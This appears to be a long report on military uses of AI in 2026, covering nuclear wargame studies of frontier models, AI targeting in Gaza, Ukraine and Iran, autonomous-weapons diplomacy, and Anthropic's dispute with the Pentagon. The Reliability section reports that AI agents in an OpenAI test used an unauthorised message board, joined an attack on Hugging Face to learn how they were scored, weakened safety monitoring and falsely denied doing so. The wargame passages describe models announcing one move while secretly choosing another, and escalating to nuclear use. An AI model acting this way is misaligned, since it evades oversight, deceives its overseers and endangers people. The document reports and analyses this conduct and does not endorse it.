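### Nuclear crises between frontier models, 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, set newer models against each other in longer contests. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move about the replacement.

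At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. Claude never reached all-out war, but it used tactical weapons in 86% of its games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

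Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of any other model. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost to every other model it played. Its game against itself ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing, and was apparently the only game in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. In games with a fixed final turn, it always used nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time. Its opponents had often noted its record of restraint shortly before it launched a nuclear attack.

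The scoring rules explain some of this. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but a player could still win after using nuclear weapons. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but under these rules a concession usually lost territory and gained nothing in return. A real government that concedes something may avoid a war, keep an ally or win the next election. The rules cannot explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 was sometimes restrained under the same rules. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

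Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than a firm prohibition, and that the model crossed that threshold when defeat looked certain. Outsiders cannot confirm this without OpenAI's training records. If he is right, a model could pass a safety test whose scenarios have no deadline, yet behave very differently in a real crisis, where ultimatums are common.

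### Language, wording and chance

The language a model reasons in can matter as much as a deadline. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a contest between two fictional countries. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, and those weapons were already armed. The instructions stressed winning, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent wrote three versions, with the model's side losing, level or far ahead, and tested each in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

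Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language or the state of the game. The three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often, at least when their side was ahead. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When it was losing, it launched in about 90% of runs in either language.

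To find the cause, Touchent kept the prompt in English and varied only the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt never did. Touchent suspects this reflects Japanese writing about the bombings of 1945, but could not inspect the training data. Adding the instruction to write out all its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. An office could easily add such an instruction to its standard prompt without expecting it to affect the model's advice.

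Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. These refusals are also evidence of restraint, although they disappeared once the question looked like a game. Military planners often use war games, so a model cannot safely assume that its answer in a game has no real consequences.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found much more restraint. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt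 five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that AI advisers that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

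The country a model advised affected its answers more than added pressure did. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some governments do threaten early nuclear use to deter stronger neighbours. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

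The models often changed their answers when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell that the next might contradict it. Asking several times and showing all the answers would be a simple precaution, though consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

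GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments of 2026, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups while holding the model fixed.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One of five responses to a described crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Each move in a long contest with another nuclear power | About one game in six |
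| Payne, deadline | The same, with a fixed final turn | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | The last move against an opponent unable to retaliate | Every run |

The model chose nuclear use more often when the set-up rewarded it more and treated defeat as final. A headline figure such as "95% of games" therefore depends on the rules as well as the model, and cannot be used to predict how often the same model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real military headquarters.

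### How people use automated advice

A model's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

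They did so in 23% of those rounds. People with the least background in AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount about 25%, and those with the most about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also trusted a well-tested human analyst more than a well-tested algorithm, but when both were still in training, they trusted the algorithm more.

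Changing an answer is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it is often the right choice. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified. Training may be the reason, though the cadets were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in AI. The task, identifying an aircraft, also had a right answer, unlike judging a recommendation to blockade a port.

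Real accidents have resulted both from trusting military computers and from distrusting them. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after their equipment misidentified the planes and the crews followed its settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. Simply telling officers to distrust the computer would have helped only in the first case.

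### What simulations can and cannot show

Simulations are good at exposing models' tendencies, inconsistency and sensitivity to wording. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and negotiations in the next is unreliable, whatever the right answer is. Researchers can also simulate thousands of crises without any real one occurring.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of how a staff with real stakes would use a model. Officers would question the advice, ask allies, consult lawyers and wait for better information, and none of the experiments with language models measured whether they would follow the model's advice. Military versions will also have different instructions, documents and training from the public models that most researchers test, which could make them safer or more dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points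 out that no method can yet verify that an advanced model will not make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games played only by models reveal nothing about how human leaders would behave, because war games are a way of studying human judgment. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict what a president would do, but a much weaker one to testing a model before it advises a president, because the test is meant to examine the model's own behaviour.

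Panda and Reddie also suggest, plausibly, that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. To deter enemies, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024. If the explanation is right, developers could reduce escalation by training models on more writing about compromise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

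### How AI could calm a crisis

Good information has calmed crises before. American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He considered it in secret for six days before addressing the public. Several advisers at first favoured an air strike, but by then he had chosen a naval blockade. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. A model could help in such crises by finding missile sites sooner or comparing conflicting warnings faster.

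Planning tools might help before a crisis begins. Lamparth and colleagues, who are otherwise wary of military use, suggest that cheap simulations could let governments test many more ways of avoiding accidental escalation. Panda and Reddie see models assisting human players, for example by proposing how an adversary might respond or writing the next turn of a game. An official who has watched colleagues in a game mistake an exercise for an attack may be less likely to repeat the mistake in a real crisis.

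There is less evidence for these benefits than for the claim that models can escalate crises. No published experiment appears to have compared how well expert teams with an AI adviser and expert teams without one managed a crisis. In Payne's games, which provide a little evidence on forecasting, the models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well but missed some of the most dangerous ones. In one game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike but still forecast a milder move.

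Better information can also frighten the other side. Software that finds hidden missile launchers reassures its owner but gives the country with the launchers a reason to use them early. Much also depends on how leaders use the time AI saves. If a staff finishes six hours of work in one, a president can think for five more hours or strike five hours sooner. A government that wants its leaders to have more time to think could set a minimum time for discussion, at least when no incoming attack forces a decision.

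### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's joint statement of November 2024 is one of several commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all made similar commitments. Their list does not include North Korea or Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

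The American and Chinese statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It covers the decision to launch but not the advice that leads to it. A model could therefore sort the warning data, estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the president's options without violating the statement. Governments may also be tempted to hand more control to automated systems. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by such systems can be more credible because people have less control over them.

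Neither government appears to have withdrawn from the 2024 statement, but nuclear diplomacy has since deteriorated. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still thinks governments might cooperate more easily on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone.

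Recent contacts between Washington and Beijing give that view some support. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel would give one side a way to tell the other that an alarming move was an accident, which the 2024 statement does not do.

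In November, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. It rules out very little if an officer who switches on an automatic air-defence system counts as involved, but it forbids ship defences that both navies already use if a person must approve every shot.

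## Target selection and autonomous weapons in the wars of 2022–2026

Armed forces have used AI in the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In most of the known cases, software helped people pick targets, or steered a weapon towards a target that a person had picked. Weapons that choose their own targets seem to have been rare. Governments have published little about this, and many details come from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously. Those details deserve less confidence than documents or statements from named officials.

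### Israel's target lists in Gaza

In November 2023, Israel's military published an article about a "target factory" that used AI software called the Gospel to quickly recommend targets, mostly buildings. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that intelligence officers used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that software produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

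Nearly everything known about another system, Lavender, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said it used surveillance data to score how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army let units rely on its lists after officers checked a few hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The officers also described a rule, set by commanders, not by software, that allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

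The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a database can include a score. They differ mainly on how much officers relied on Lavender. Testimony from six people with direct experience is fairly strong evidence of what their own units did, but nobody outside the military has been able to test the 90% figure.

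### Microsoft cuts off an intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the same two outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it choose bombing targets. Microsoft had announced three months earlier that it had found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people. After the Guardian's report, it opened a second review.

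On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

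Suppliers rarely cut off a military customer during a war, and this case shows that a large company can do so without much obvious damage to itself. But Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, and the unit had reportedly moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article. Microsoft also had to learn from journalists what a customer was doing in its data centres, and a developer whose model runs on a secret military network can see even less of how it is used.

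### Guidance for the last few hundred metres in Ukraine

Small explosive drones, steered by a pilot through an onboard camera, now cause much of the killing in Ukraine. Both armies jam the radio link, and a drone also tends to lose its signal as it drops towards the ground. Terminal guidance allows the drone to keep steering towards its target if the link fails. The pilot places a box around a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks the vehicle by matching the contents of the box from one video frame to the next.

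Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures are rough because they rest largely on interviews, but the gain is large enough to explain why both sides want the technology. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

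A drone of this kind is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because a person chose the target. But if smoke then hides the tank, the software may lock onto a nearby car, and a pilot with no link to the drone cannot stop the attack. Drones that search for targets on their own are less common. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that armed forces had used them in a few places but not widely.

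Terminal guidance needs only a small vision network on a cheap chip, so a frontier developer's refusal to support autonomous weapons has almost no effect on it.

### Maven and Claude in American operations

The best-documented targeting system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works, based on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished company documents. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target. When a user selects the box, the system compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or missile that could hit the target. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

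In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The exercises are good evidence of speed, but there appear to be no published figures on the share of targets that were correct.

Named officials have confirmed that Central Command used AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

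Claude's contribution is less certain. In early March, a Washington Post story, reprinted in The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cited anonymous sources who said that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder noted that the Guardian had also described the system as recommending weapons and using automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on that does not recommend targets directly. Maven was combining data and assessing bomb damage before it included any language model, and Claude seems mostly to help its parts work together and make them simpler to use.

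The two accounts could both be true if other software produced the rankings and Claude presented them. Whether Claude produced the rankings or only presented them matters for a developer's usage policy, but probably not for an officer reading the list. An unnamed official at the agency that ran part of Maven said in Katrina Manson's book on the project that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

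American forces also reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Scientific American, *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*). Nobody has explained publicly what it did there. In November Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude against it (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026), but Iran has a strong motive to say so, and the accusation adds little to the evidence. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had also used Claude, to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

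### Strikes on a van and a school

Correct detection can still lead to a wrong decision, as a 2019 strike illustrates. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine why it was there.

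On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Defense One reports 175 dead. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, American media described the internal investigation, drawing on interviews with officials. According to a summary of that report by CCTV, China's state broadcaster, satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system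 that was not connected to the main target database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, because the investigators also blamed old imagery, poor intelligence and staff cuts. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on old maps and databases. Two things do seem new. Officers apparently assumed that the software was making a check that nobody had designed it to make, and they were working through a list so long that few people could have considered each entry afresh. Defense One's conclusion that speed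 overwhelmed verification is plausible, but no public record shows how long anyone spent on this target.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the deadly school strike in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

### How a person can approve everything and control very little

Suppose software has chosen the names on a target list, their order, and the evidence shown beside each one, and an officer must approve each name before an attack. An officer with no other source of information can check only whether an entry looks like the others, and so has the authority to reject a name but little basis for doing so. Officers usually need a reason only when they reject a name, which makes approval more likely, as does automation bias.

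Human review can catch errors when reviewers have time and can see the original material. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a spreadsheet that appeared in several people's files, in some cases as the only incriminating evidence. He recognised it as a list of about 1,000 pupils due to sit final exams. A reviewer with 20 seconds and only a summary might not have opened it.

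A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the officer who reviews a system's list of targets. In a town of 100,000 people, 500 are combatants. The system correctly flags 90% of the combatants (450 people) and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else (1,990 people). Only about 18% of the 2,440 people on the list are combatants, even though the system classifies about 98% of the town's residents correctly. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve the whole list in under 14 hours.

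The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Reviewers remove half of the wrong names | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| The system wrongly flags 0.2% of others, not 2% | 450 | 199 | 69% |
| The town has 10,000 combatants, not 500 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

If about half of the wrong names were women's, checking whether each name belongs to a man, as the Israeli officer described, would have roughly the effect shown in the second row. The last row uses the same software as the first. A system that performed well among soldiers at the front could therefore do very badly in a city, where combatants are a small part of the population.

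Responsible Statecraft wrote that Lavender had a "10% false positive rate", which would mean that it flagged 10% of the people who were not militants. The officers' figure was instead the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. For 90% of the names in the invented town to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 50 of the 99,500 others, or 0.05%. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, that would still be 3,700 people. The officers also said that the number of names rose or fell with the cut-off score that commanders chose, so the error rate depended partly on a human decision.

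Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could give each of the 2,440 names a slower, half-hour review in about six days. A commander may object that the combatants will have moved by then, which is sometimes true. In the war with Iran, though, fast targeting did not bring a quick victory. Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

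### What a ban on fully autonomous weapons leaves out

The system in the invented town would not break a rule against fully autonomous weapons, because a person approves every attack. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a campaign for robot arms control, told Scientific American that Lavender and the Gospel also fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, even though "you've automated, essentially, the targeting element." The same rule would forbid a missile that searches an empty stretch of ocean for a particular class of warship, although that missile is much less likely to kill a civilian.

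A rule that someone must approve each strike still has some value, because it limits how many strikes a force can carry out and leaves a person who can refuse and whom a court can question. But a developer that wants to prevent the deaths of people wrongly placed on a list also has to ask how many of the system's flags are correct where it will be used, how much time reviewers have, and whether they can see the original evidence. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, would also ask what happens after the strike. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm.

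Few of these answers are public. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the accuracy of the AI's output. She noted that no law prevents the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

### Reliability

Dario Amodei has objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable for them. Events in 2026 gave him new evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers the most striking case. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it meant to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly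 to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

In October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These agents worked on software and had no weapons. A guidance chip that matches pixels cannot do anything comparable, and it typically fails by following the wrong object. The cases are relevant to jobs that an armed force might give to a general-purpose agent, such as coordinating fifty drones over several hours. Pentagon rules require an autonomous weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended. OpenAI is one of the world's leading developers, and its agents got past limits it had set for them in a test it was running itself.

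Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, a problem David Parnas worried about with missile-defence satellites in 1985. Hundreds of copies could therefore exceed their orders together, whereas soldiers who exceed theirs seldom do so in such numbers. On present evidence, putting a frontier model in charge of choosing whom to attack would be reckless. Developers who rely on this judgement will need another argument if the models become dependable.

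### The case for autonomy, and the case against

Sometimes no person can make the targeting decision. A drone that loses its link must either abort or continue without an operator, and an army whose drones always abort gives an advantage to the side with better jammers. Crews defending a ship or a base may have only seconds to stop dozens of incoming drones. Autonomy could also spare civilians, since a drone that stays locked on a truck is less likely to hit the house beside it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine can hold fire in doubtful cases because it does not need to protect its own life. For a country like Ukraine, which is fighting a larger army, machines can also take the place of soldiers who would otherwise die.

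Some drones can resist jamming while staying under human control. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which lets the pilot keep control until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. The case for autonomy based on speed is very strong for shooting down missiles and drones, but much weaker for attacking people, who seldom have to be killed within seconds.

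An accurate weapon can still misjudge whom to attack. Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones because a pilot saw them raise their hands and led them away. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or injured, and tell a farmer with a rifle from a combatant, against an enemy with good reason to deceive it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, raises another objection, which grows stronger as the weapons improve. Without pilots, a handful of people could launch thousands of weapons, so a government or militia that once needed many willing soldiers to carry out a massacre would need very few.

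### A contest for drone swarms and a new command

The Pentagon's clearest request for frontier models in this field was the $100 million drone-swarm contest it opened in January 2026. Bloomberg reported that the contest would move from software trials to live tests, with later stages involving sharing information about targets and finally everything from "launch to termination".

Translating spoken orders into digital instructions requires judgment because orders are often vague. If a commander says "clear the tree line", the model's translation has to specify where the tree line ends and whether to search it or attack whoever is there. OpenAI, which joined one of the teams, limited its part to this translation and left weapons and targeting to others. That limit is meaningful only if someone checks the translation before the drones act on it.

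Google gave notice on 11 February that it was leaving the contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Its withdrawal kept its own engineers from building the swarm software but probably did little to slow the project, because OpenAI and xAI were still involved.

Demand for such software is likely to grow. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent obtained the memo that sets its timetable, under which the Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing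 powers if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Most unmanned weapons still have a remote pilot, so the command's first drones may be less autonomous than its name suggests. But training pilots is expensive, so a command that is supposed to field very large numbers of cheap drones will have a strong incentive to do without pilots.

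### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Before a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to keep such weapons under human control. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and Russian objections to procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

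The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 21 November, after an all-night session, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. Campaigners, who had hoped that treaty negotiations would begin in 2026, called it a "watered-down mandate", as ABC News reported. The members had already told an expert group in 2023 to formulate elements of a possible agreement, so this is at most a small step forward, and the technology can change a lot in two years.

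Some observers and former officers want willing countries to write a treaty outside the Geneva talks. Governments took this approach for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after similar frustrations. Most of the world joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours began to withdraw from it because they feared an invasion. A Geneva accord might also not cover much of what happened in Gaza and Iran, because the talks are about weapons that identify and attack targets themselves. Software that only lists targets for a person to approve would probably fall outside it.

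## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–2026

No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons, so for now a limit on them has to come from the Pentagon's own rules or a supplier's contract. Anthropic's contracts included limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work after it refused to remove those limits. Two federal courts have since ruled, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. The record before them includes private emails and internal memos that the public would not normally have seen for years.

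### The "any lawful use" demand

For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both limits were in force when the Pentagon contracted with Anthropic in July 2025.

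In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, and by January 2026 its terms for military users allowed even offensive cyber operations. But it refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

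Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. His memorandum included a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. But Michael could hardly accept Anthropic's limits without making an exception to Hegseth's policy.

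Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

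Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggested, since a government has most reason to fear an unreliable supplier when it depends on the product. Still, an official who really expected sabotage from Anthropic would be unlikely to force the company to keep working.

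### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have made Amazon choose between selling Claude to its cloud customers and selling cloud services to the Pentagon. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, and US forces continued to use Claude.

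The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies had already begun to stop using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for questions about nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they all remained in force.

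In court, government lawyers described a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, the Justice Department accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Under one of the two designations, they could even use it as a general tool for writing military software.

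### Profiles built from records on sale

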